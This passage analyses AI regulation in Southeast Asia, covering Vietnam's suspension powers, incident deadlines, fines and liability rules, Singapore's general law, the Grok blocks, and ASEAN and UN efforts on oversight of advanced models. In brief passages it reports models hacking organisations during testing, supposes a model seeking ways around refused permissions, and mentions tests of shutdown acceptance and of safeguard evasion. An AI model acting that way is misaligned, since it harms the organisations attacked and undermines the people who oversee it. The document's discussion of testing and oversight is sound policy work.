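During an inspection, Article 28 requires the organisation to provide technical dossiers, system logs, training data and other information that helps establish the cause of a violation or incident. Providers normally do not have to disclose source code, but Article 31 lists it among the materials that must be kept secret by officials, which suggests that officials sometimes receive it. The authorities publish inspection conclusions and decisions on sanctions.

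The Ministry of Science and Technology leads on AI, other ministries work with it in their own fields, and the People's Committees of provinces and cities manage AI within their boundaries. Articles 10 and 12 give the power of suspension to "competent" authorities, and Article 35 gives it to the state authority in charge of AI, but none of them names a particular body. A hospital in Da Nang could therefore receive a suspension order from the science ministry, the health ministry or the city. If the hospital doubts the sender's power to stop a system, it can dispute that later, but it should not leave a dangerous system running in the meantime.

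### Three grounds for stopping a system

| Provision | Systems covered | Ground | What the authority can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10(6) | Any risk level | Inspection or monitoring finds discrepancies or dishonest declarations | Reclassification, more documents or temporary suspension |
| Article 12(3) | Any risk level | A serious incident, where the authority thinks it necessary | Temporary suspension, recall or reassessment |
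| Article 35(2) | Systems in operation before 1 March 2026, during their grace period | The authority finds a risk of serious harm | Suspension or termination |

None of these provisions makes poor human oversight a ground in itself. An inspector can still use Article 10 against the bank whose officers sign each loan after one minute if its documents describe independent approval and its logs show only signatures, because that is a discrepancy. A bank that accurately described its weak review would be harder to suspend under this article, although an inspector could still dispute the classification.

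Article 12 can apply to near misses, because in VGP's translation a serious incident includes an event that "poses a risk of causing" significant harm. The article also covers systems that are not high-risk. The chest-pain software is not on the Prime Minister's list, but if it cleared several patients who were having heart attacks, the authority could order the hospital to stop using it.

Of the three powers, only the one in Article 35 expressly allows termination, and it ends with the grace periods in 2027. The three provisions set no maximum length for a suspension and no conditions for lifting it, so a deployer should ask for those conditions in writing as soon as it receives an order.

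### The first 72 hours

Vietnam's Decree 142 requires a preliminary report within 72 hours of discovering a serious incident and within five working days for other incidents, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026). Earlier drafts allowed less time.

The 72 hours include weekends. If a nurse discovers on Friday at 4 p.m. that the software has been clearing the wrong patients, the report is due on Monday at 4 p.m. If the compliance officer returns on Monday morning, only a few hours are left. The hospital needs someone on call who can stop the software, save the logs before routine deletion, trace the patients already sent home and tell the provider. It should report what it knows by the deadline and correct the details afterwards.

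Reports go through the national AI portal, which opened on 28 August 2026, according to the government's online newspaper (*Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo*, 2026). The portal opened almost four months after the decree took effect and almost two months after the deadline for notifying the ministry of systems already in use.

### Why the reported fines differ

Vietnam's draft AI law linked fines to turnover, and VietNamNet reported a maximum of 2 per cent of an organisation's previous-year revenue for serious violations. The law that the National Assembly passed sets no amounts. Article 29 leaves administrative sanctions to the government, and Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law* points out that fines become enforceable only once the government issues a sanctioning decree.

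Decree 401/2026 is probably not the missing decree, although it resembles it. The government issued it on 4 November 2026, according to Báo Thanh tra's *Thẩm quyền xử phạt của thanh tra* (2026), and it takes effect on 22 December, according to Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026). It sets maximum fines of VND 100 million for individuals and VND 200 million for organisations, but for violations in the "digital technology industry". That industry has its own law, and the AI statute repealed that law's chapter on AI.

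The offences described in Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) fit that reading. Failing to supply data to the industry database, or share data with it, carries a fine of VND 10–60 million. Intentionally obstructing lawful work on digital products, or aiding prohibited activity, carries a fine of VND 90–140 million. A prosecutor might stretch "obstructing" to cover an engineer who disables a stop button, but the offence protects the industry's work rather than the people who supervise its products. An earlier draft, summarised by index.vn, had the same overall ceilings but lower minimum or maximum fines for some offences, which explains some of the differences between reports.

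| Document | Maximum fine | Use against poor human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Draft AI law | 2 per cent of annual revenue for serious violations | None; the figure is not in the final law |
| AI statute | No amount | Depends on a government decree |
| Decree 401 | VND 200 million for an organisation | No reported offence of inadequate oversight |

As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have issued a decree setting fines for breaches of the AI statute itself. The ban on disabling or falsifying human oversight is binding, but there is no known fine for violating it. The statute allows criminal prosecution for sufficiently serious violations, and the authorities can suspend a system without imposing a fine.

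Even if Decree 401 applied, its maximum fine of VND 200 million (about US$7,700) would be a weak deterrent. Signing loans instead of reviewing all 1,000 applications saves the bank 323 hours a month. If a credit officer costs VND 100,000 an hour, that is about VND 32 million a month, so the maximum fine would cancel little more than six months of savings.

Data law carries heavier penalties. Decree 330, in force since 19 August 2026, punishes breaches of the personal data and cybersecurity laws, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Issues Cybersecurity and Personal Data Protection Sanctions Decree* (2026). The firm adds that, under the data protection law, illegal cross-border transfers can draw a fine of 5 per cent of the previous year's revenue. A bank that sent applicants' files abroad without the required safeguards could therefore face a far larger fine than a bank whose officers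 never read the files.

### Who compensates the injured person

Under Article 29, the deployer of a high-risk system must compensate the injured person even if everyone managed and used the system according to the rules. The deployer is exempt if the injured person caused the damage entirely and intentionally, or if the damage resulted from force majeure or a state of emergency. If an outsider hacked the system, the outsider is liable, and the deployer or provider shares that liability if its own fault let the outsider in.

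This is a considerable advantage for patients, because someone injured by a listed surgical robot can claim from the hospital without working out whether the surgeon, the hospital or a software company made the mistake. The hospital may then ask the provider, the developer or another party to reimburse it, "subject to any agreement between the parties", in VGP's words.

That phrase has two possible meanings. Conventus Law reads it narrowly, so that the hospital can recover the money only if the contract provides for it, the developer was at fault, or there is some other legal basis. The phrase could also give the hospital a right to reimbursement unless the contract limits it, but deployers can't rely on that broader reading. If the hospital pays a patient VND 500 million and its contract caps the supplier's contribution at VND 200 million, the hospital loses VND 300 million on either reading.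 Deployers therefore need an express indemnity and insurance, which the statute encourages but does not require.

This strict form of liability applies only to high-risk systems. Once a credit officer's approval takes loan software off the high-risk list, a wrongly rejected applicant has to claim under ordinary civil law. The approval also exempts the bank from a conformity assessment, and it has both effects even if the officer did not read the file.

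### Singapore's general law

Singapore's government answers calls for mandatory oversight by pointing to laws that already apply. How much they achieve depends on the kind of harm.

Negligence claims are strongest for physical injury. A patient has to show that the hospital owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused the injury. If the hospital had too few doctors and therefore let the chest-pain software discharge patients, the patient can challenge that arrangement as well as an individual doctor's judgement. A rejected loan applicant has a much weaker claim, because her loss is purely financial and a bank does not ordinarily owe anyone a loan.

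Singapore's courts have already decided a contract case about a failed override. Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange there, changed some passwords in April 2017 but did not update a program that depended on them. The program could no longer get outside prices, and the exchange ran short of orders. Software belonging to a trader, B2C2, then sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. The Court of Appeal held in 2020 that this broke the contract, which described completed trades as irreversible. It also rejected Quoine's argument that the trades were void for mistake. On that question it looked at what B2C2's programmer had known or believed, because the software had no knowledge of its own.

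Quoine had the technical power to reverse the trades but no legal right to do so. The distributor could face the same problem if it recalled a payment or cancelled an order that its payments agent had accepted. A right to reverse automated mistakes belongs in the contract, with a time limit that the other side can accept.

The Personal Data Protection Act applies to human oversight indirectly. An organisation must make a reasonable effort to keep personal data accurate if it is likely to use the data for a decision about someone. A bank might breach that duty if its software read a monthly income as an annual one and nobody checked. The regulator can fine an organisation up to S$1 million, or 10 per cent of its turnover in Singapore if that is higher. After hackers stole the records of 1.5 million patients in 2018, the regulator fined the public health system's technology agency S$750,000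 and the hospital group SingHealth S$250,000. Staff had failed to act properly on warning signs. No AI was involved, but the case shows that the regulator can punish an organisation under data law when its staff fail to respond to warnings. It cannot use that law to punish an organisation that uses accurate data fairly but makes a poor decision to refuse someone.

Online safety law is narrower. The Broadcasting Act lets the authorities order online services to block seriously harmful content, and a law that Parliament passed in November 2025 gives victims of abuses such as fake intimate images a way to seek relief. These laws could apply to a chatbot that produces such images, but they don't help a job applicant.

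### The Grok blocks

The region's best-known action against an AI system was also about images. In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress real women and children in photographs. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later.

| | Indonesia | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Communications ministry | Communications regulator, MCMC |
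| Legal basis | A 2020 regulation that requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which bans obscene and grossly offensive content |
| Blocked | 10 January | 11 January |
| Restored | 1 February, after 22 days | 23 January, after 12 days |
| Terms | Written commitments from X to prevent misuse; continued checks and a new block if violations recur | Added safeguards, with continued monitoring |

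The Philippines also blocked Grok in mid-January and restored it within about a week, after similar promises.

Malaysia's reasons come closest to a judgement on oversight. MCMC had sent notices demanding effective safeguards, and objected that the replies relied mainly on users to report bad images. In effect, it refused to accept correction after the fact in place of prevention, since a woman who reports a fake nude has already suffered from it. But MCMC did not ask for a person to approve images, which would have been impossible at that volume, and filters alone could meet its terms.

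The blocks were quick and led a foreign company to make changes within weeks. They were also crude. They applied to everyone, including people who used Grok for ordinary work, and anyone with a virtual private network could get around them. A hospital or bank could not easily go without a system for three weeks unless it had rehearsed working manually.

### Looking for a penalty for poor oversight

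In October 2025 the Philippine privacy commission ordered World, a project that scans people's irises to prove that they are human, to stop processing personal data in the country. It objected that people who were offered money had not freely consented. Vietnam has also prepared fines of VND 20–30 million for sharing false or defamatory information on social media, according to SGGP's *Vietnam to hike fines for social media violations under new decree* (2026).

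The nearest thing to a sanction for inadequate human checking is a 2025 order by Singapore's High Court that a lawyer personally pay the other side S$800 because his submissions cited a case that an AI tool had invented. The court relied on its ordinary power over costs and a lawyer's duties, not on a rule about AI.

No authority in Southeast Asia is publicly known to have penalised a company or agency specifically for inadequate human oversight of an AI system. One reason may be that Vietnam's duties are new and many systems are still within their grace periods. Gathering evidence is probably the more lasting obstacle. A screenshot is enough to prove that a chatbot produced an obscene image, but proving that a loan officer did not really review 600 files takes logs, interviews and perhaps a test with known errors. Supervisors may also have settled some cases without publishing them, as banking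 supervisors often do.

### The request for an 18-month moratorium

Kashyap recounts that on 27 February 2026 the Computer and Communications Industry Association asked for an 18-month moratorium on Vietnam's law to give companies more time to comply. The law took effect two days later, as scheduled.

Later events supported part of the complaint. On 1 March, a provider could not know whether its system was high-risk, because the list of high-risk systems did not exist yet. MLex reports that the government released Decree 142 on 7 May, six days after it took effect. The list followed in the middle of the year. The filing portal opened at the end of August, and it is unreasonable to require providers to file before then.

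But the law already gave existing systems in healthcare, education and finance 18 months to comply, until 1 September 2027. A moratorium of the same length would have ended that day, giving those systems little extra time unless the grace period started afterwards, in which case they could have waited until March 2029 to comply. While it lasted, the moratorium would mainly have exempted new systems from the rules and, if it covered the whole law, suspended the authorities' power to stop a dangerous system.

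Kashyap answers that deployers can test while they wait. If the supplier refuses to disclose its own tests, a hospital can test more, narrow the use or decline the product. He concedes that tests cover only what somebody examined and do not prove a system safe. Voluntary testing has the further weakness that a hospital can ignore a bad result unless an authority can see it.

It would have been better to split the request, postponing filings and certificates until the list, the portal and the assessment bodies were ready, but keeping the duty to allow human intervention and the power to suspend from the first day, since neither needs a technical standard.

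### Staff and technical capacity

Vietnam's authorities have wide powers, but there is little public evidence that they have enough staff to use them. The delay to the portal and the early uncertainty over who was licensed to assess systems are bad signs, though they concern administration more than technical skill.

If providers notify 500 high-risk systems and each yearly inspection takes two people five days, the inspections require 5,000 working days a year, or 25 full-time inspectors working 200 days each. This excludes time spent on complaints about low-risk systems. Five days might be enough to read the logs and interview the reviewers, but properly testing a reviewer can take a month. An inspector with less time could ask for the organisation's own test results and repeat a small part of the test.

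As Kashyap notes, a foreign supplier may be hard for the authorities to reach, but the bank or hospital that chose its model is in Vietnam and can be held responsible for checking it. However, this places the burden on the party that may know least about how the model works. A provincial hospital may have no more technical staff than the province's inspectors.

Elsewhere, regulators' capacity depends on their older mandates. The communications authorities in Indonesia and Malaysia have long blocked websites, which helps explain why they could act against Grok within days. That experience helps little in judging whether a credit officer has real authority. Singapore's financial and health supervisors are better equipped for such work because they already examine models and medical devices, but they can supervise only the sectors they license. To recruit people who can read a system's logs,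 Malaysia's proposed central authority would have to compete with the banks and technology companies it is meant to supervise.

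## Coordinating oversight of advanced AI across borders

Vietnam's authorities can inspect a hospital that uses an AI model and order the hospital to stop using it, but they cannot inspect the company in San Francisco or Beijing that trained the model. Most of the region's rules have the same limit. They bind deployers and the providers of finished products, while American and Chinese companies develop most advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the agents that run on them).

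### What a deployer can veto

In Vietnam the limit is part of the law's design. Under Decree 142, providers classify systems, and a model is classified only as a component of a system, according to index.vn. If the distributor buys its payments agent from a Hanoi start-up that uses an American model, the start-up classifies the agent, but nobody has to classify the model on its own, even if a hundred other products in Vietnam depend on it.

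| Decision | Who makes it | What the deployer can do |
|---|---|---|
| What the model learns from and which behaviour training rewards | Developer | Choose another model |
| How the developer uses a new model internally | Developer | Nothing |
| When a new version replaces the old one | Developer | Test the new version first, if the contract gives it time |
| Which tasks, tools and permissions the model gets | Deployer | Set them |
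| Whether a particular action goes ahead | Deployer, at an approval checkpoint | Refuse it |
| Whether to keep using the model | Deployer | Suspend it, in its own organisation only |

A deployer can therefore control what a model is able to do on its premises, but it can't change the model's tendencies. Suppose a model looks for a way around a refused permission in one task out of 10,000. The deployer can withhold the tools the model would need to succeed, but the model will still have that tendency, both there and at every other company that uses it.

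The distributor might not notice. At 400 payments a day, its agent completes 8,000 tasks in a month of 20 working days. An average month would bring 0.8 such attempts, with a 45 per cent chance of none. Two hundred similar companies would together average 160 attempts a month. Anyone who received reports from all of them would soon see a pattern, which is a good reason to share incident reports across companies and borders.

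AI models can cause harm before they are deployed. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in July 2026 that their models had acted on their own, according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). In Anthropic's case, models hacked three organisations during testing. ASEAN's expanded guide of 2025 described the risks of highly advanced models as "not widespread in ASEAN at this time". That may have been accurate about how the region used AI, but a model being tested abroad could attack a company in Jakarta that has never bought it.

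Regulating systems still makes sense because the harm a model does depends heavily on its use, and Vietnam can enforce a rule against a hospital in Da Nang. The EU and California already place some duties on the developers of the most capable models, and Southeast Asia benefits when the EU and California enforce them. But the region has no vote on those duties, and European or Californian officials do not have to tell a ministry in Jakarta what they learn.

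Models with downloadable weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, give the deployer more control. One is SEA-LION, which developers in Singapore trained on Southeast Asian languages. Users have downloaded it more than 200,000 times, according to *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026). A bank that runs such a model on its own servers can keep an old version indefinitely and can try to train the model to stop an unwanted behavior. But the bank gives up the developer's monitoring, and nobody can recall the copies if a dangerous flaw turns up.

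### ASEAN's working group and safety network

ASEAN set up a Working Group on AI Governance in Phnom Penh in March 2024, and in January 2025 the digital ministers made it responsible for coordinating all of ASEAN's AI initiatives. Singapore's IMDA chairs it. IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)* lists the group's tasks, which include writing regional frameworks and standards, sharing research and training officials. The expanded guide is its best-known product.

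The group cannot demand information from developers, but Microsoft and Google are partners. In 2025 the group held one meeting around a Microsoft seminar and another around a training programme with Google. Officials can learn a good deal from these partnerships about models they cannot inspect. However, they also come to rely for information on companies whose models they may later need to criticise, so independent tests would be valuable.

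The ASEAN AI Safety Network, or AI SAFE, might in time supply such tests. In Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, ASEAN leaders adopted the declaration on its establishment (ASEAN, 2025). The network will support the working group with research, training and advice on safeguards. It is voluntary and non-binding, according to CADE Project's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, and its partners include civil society groups, companies and universities.

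The ASEAN AI Safety Network has taken longer to set up than its sponsors hoped. In October 2025, Malaysia expected the network's Kuala Lumpur office to open in early 2026, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia spearheads formation of Asean AI Safety Network*. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January 2026, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). But on 18 July, ASEAN Secretary-General Kao said in Shanghai that the network "will be formally established within this year" (*Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, 2026). As of early December, the network does not appear to have published a test, a standard or an incident report.

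MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025) describes plans for a permanent secretariat, but ASEAN leaders left ministers to work out the funding model. The budget will largely determine what the network can do. A staff of five could collect incident reports from national regulators and look for patterns that a distributor would miss. Testing an advanced model takes engineers, computing power and often the developer's cooperation, so the network would have to rely on members that already do such testing, at present mainly Singapore.

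### A research agenda and joint tests

Singapore has made more progress with looser groups of researchers and testing bodies. In April 2025 it hosted more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from leading American AI companies and Chinese universities. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj, Ong and colleagues, 2025), divides AI safety research into three areas: assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, and controlling systems after deployment through monitoring and intervention.

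Nearly all of a deployer's powers fall in the last area. The developer builds the system, and outsiders can assess only what the developer lets them see. Bengio and colleagues compare the cooperation they want to that of rival aircraft makers, which share safety information because a crash hurts the whole industry. The comparison is reasonable for some topics. For example, a better method for checking whether a model accepts shutdown would not obviously help either China or the US overtake the other. But the participants agreed only on what is worth studying, and no company has to carry out the research or act on a bad result.

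Singapore is also the only Southeast Asian member of an international network of AI safety institutes, which governments launched in November 2024. It led a joint exercise in which nine members, though not the US, tested two models with downloadable weights in ten languages. The testers used more than 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. People and another AI model graded the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI model's grades did not always match the human ones.

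The ten languages included Malay but not Thai, Vietnamese, Khmer, Burmese or Filipino. A hospital in Bangkok therefore cannot assume that its chatbot refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Thai as in English.

In a later exercise, members tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. They were more interested in how to test an agent than in grading particular models. The region's regulators need shared methods like these before they can rely on one another's results. However, the exercises have no legal effect, so a model that does badly in them can stay on the market.

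### Calls for human control at the UN

All ASEAN members are represented at the UN, where the General Assembly decided in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts assess evidence but do not prescribe policy, and neither the panel nor the dialogue can inspect AI developers. Governments held the first dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Kao, it closed with the message that success would depend on concrete action before the next meeting as well as on the principles adopted.

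On 22 September 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight". He had joined the leaders of 19 other countries and the European Commission in a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, on frontier models. According to AsiaOne, the leaders called on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, and on UN members to explore creating an international institution. The institution would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

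*Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026), in the Straits Times, describes the same declaration in stronger terms, as a call for binding government oversight. AsiaOne's summary is more detailed, and a promise to "explore" an institution does not commit anyone to creating one.

Wong's sentence also does not specify who exercises the control. Humans are in control of AI when a loan officer rejects a score, a developer's safety team delays a release or a government halts a training run, but only the safety team and the government can affect the model itself.

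His foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, was more specific at the General Assembly on 26 September. He asked governments to consider a UN framework convention and suggested an institution with some of the functions of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He also called for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do and ways to intervene when they go wrong. He thought it was too late to ask for a halt because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake.

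The ITU and the IAEA work for different reasons. A telephone network that ignores common standards has trouble connecting to the others, so ITU members gain by complying. The IAEA deals with states that might gain by cheating. Its inspectors have a right of access under international agreements, and they count material that is hard to make and hide. AI safety looks more like the IAEA's problem, because a developer can get ahead of a rival by skipping a test. But anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them, which is not true of uranium. The large numbers of chips needed for training would be easier to count than copies of the weights.

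A framework convention usually starts with principles and adds firmer duties later, which can take years. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding emissions targets did not enter into force until 2005. The US may not take part. On the day of Wong's post, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Without the US, the convention would not cover many of the developers it is most important to include.

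### Military AI

The UN panel and dialogue cover only non-military uses, so diplomats discuss weapons in other forums. ASEAN's defence ministers adopted a joint statement on AI in the defence sector in Penang in February 2025. It is a political commitment to cooperate and share experience, and it does not set a binding rule on who must approve an attack.

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write the text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The Philippines has long argued for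 a treaty.

Balakrishnan asked the General Assembly whether it wanted the nuclear button in the hands of a human being or an AI. That case is easy because the harm is irreversible and even a short delay for a human decision is worthwhile. Missile defence on a warship is a harder case. If a missile will strike in 20 seconds, an officer who must approve each shot may be too slow. The commander can still decide beforehand where, when and against what the system may fire, and keep someone at the controls who can switch it off. Trading firms limit their software in a similar way.

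A rule that required only "human control" might allow this arrangement, but it might also allow a system that nobody watches once it is switched on. The drafters in Geneva would do better to specify who holds the veto and when. ASEAN's distinction between human-in-the-loop and human-over-the-loop could help them, even though ASEAN's Guide excludes military systems.

### How far voluntary norms reach

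Defenders of ASEAN's approach can point to its speed. Singapore's 2019 framework became the core of a regional guide within five years, and no parliament had to ratify it. IMDA revised its framework for agents after four months, and few legislatures could revise a law that quickly. In an abstract published by Solum, Han-Wei Liu treats the regional guides as a shared floor on which each country builds its own rules, and he thinks this is largely how ASEAN is supposed to work. Voluntary texts can also win support from people in rival countries. American and Chinese researchers would have found it much harder to negotiate a treaty than to agree on the Singapore Consensus.

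The argument against these norms is that they do not bind the developers whose conduct matters most. The guides mainly address deployers, whom national law can already reach, and a developer loses nothing by ignoring them.

Voluntary cooperation between governments can also lose its basis suddenly. In October 2024, ASEAN and US leaders issued a statement on AI in which they promised to share knowledge voluntarily (ASEAN, 2024). They described their cooperation as complementary to national efforts such as President Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. Trump revoked the order about three months later, which the statement could not have prevented.

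The objection holds for developers but is weaker for everyone else. People readily adopt voluntary norms that save them trouble, such as a common vocabulary or test method. They are much less likely to follow norms that are expensive or slow them down relative to a rival. ASEAN can therefore leave shared terms and test methods to voluntary guides, but getting information from developers will probably require a contract or a law.

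### Minimum terms, shared tests and joint bargaining

In June 2026, Indonesia's digital minister, Meutya Hafid, called for ASEAN to develop a joint framework for AI governance. She was worried that unequal access to AI would widen the gaps within and between countries, according to Astro Awani's *Indonesia gesa ASEAN bangunkan rangka kerja tadbir urus AI bersama* (2026). She wanted to keep control over data and have models that understand local languages and values, but she did not want governments to slow AI down.

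Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027. Baharudin reports that it plans to align members' approaches to AI governance more closely and invest in shared toolkits. But Singapore's main aims are wider use of AI and easier movement of data across borders, and its digital minister, Josephine Teo, has warned against a narrow view of "AI sovereignty". The two governments could easily disagree about data. An agreement on minimum terms for oversight would avoid most of that dispute, because it concerns what people may do, not where the data is.

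Such terms could fit on one page:

- Every high-risk use has a named person with final authority.
- Where a person must approve an output, silence does not count as approval.
- Someone who is on duty can stop the system.
- Reviewers regularly face test cases with known errors.
- Deployers report serious incidents to a register that all members can read.

A country with little law on AI, such as Laos, could copy these terms into a ministry's rules without waiting for a statute. A company that operates in several countries could train its reviewers once. All of this would improve how people use models, but only the register would give the region information about the models themselves.

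A second proposal is for ASEAN members to recognise one another's tests. They made a similar agreement for electrical equipment in 2002, under which they accept test reports from approved laboratories in other member countries. Suppose testing a medical system takes 30 working days and the supplier sells it in six countries. Repeating the full test in each country would take 180 working days, while one common test plus eight days of further testing in each country for local patients and languages would take 78.

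The saving comes with a risk, because one careless test could let a bad product into six countries. Recognition should end when the supplier changes the underlying model, and it works only for the software. A test in Singapore can show how often the chest-pain software misses a heart attack, but not whether a doctor in Cebu notices the error, so each hospital would still have to test its own reviewers.

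Japan might join such a scheme. Japan and ASEAN commit to making their AI frameworks work better together and to cooperating on safety through the working group and AI SAFE, in a text published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. They added an AI safety and security partnership at their Manila summit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026). Japan's safety institute has already tested models alongside Singapore's.

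Joint bargaining is the only one of the three proposals aimed at developers. Members could jointly ask developers for test results in regional languages, reports of serious incidents during development, notice before a model changes, and access for independent testers. In return, members can offer access to the region's digital economy, which Kao puts at more than US$300 billion in 2025 and expects to reach US$2 trillion by 2030. Governments could start by writing these requests into their own purchasing contracts.

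Australia may make this coordination easier. Its government plans to introduce a bill in early 2027 that would require companies to allow independent evaluations of their models, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026). In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also announced a digital package with ASEAN that includes work on safety standards, though he gave few details. If Australia obtains the evaluations, ASEAN members could ask for copies, which would add very little burden for the developers.

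The harder problem is that ASEAN members disagree on whom to trust. On 15 November, Australia, Japan, Israel and the UK signed a US-led declaration on tighter control of AI supply chains, which China now dominates. Singapore had already joined Pax Silica, an earlier US-led group with a similar purpose. A day after the declaration, Malaysia called for closer cooperation on AI governance between ASEAN and China (The Star, *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails*, 2026). Liu warns that such alignments may split the meaning of "trustworthy" AI, with some governments judging a system by what it does under testing and oversight and others by where it comes from.

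Suppose a Chinese model misses 4 per cent of heart attacks in a shared test and an American one misses 6 per cent. A health ministry that chose by the results would buy the Chinese model, but one that had promised to keep Chinese technology out of its hospitals would buy the American model whatever the results.

This division weakens the region's bargaining position, because a government that has committed itself to one country can no longer tell a reluctant developer that it will buy from a competitor in the other. Members could still agree to put the same requests to whichever developers they buy from and share the answers, so that all eleven would know which companies had refused.
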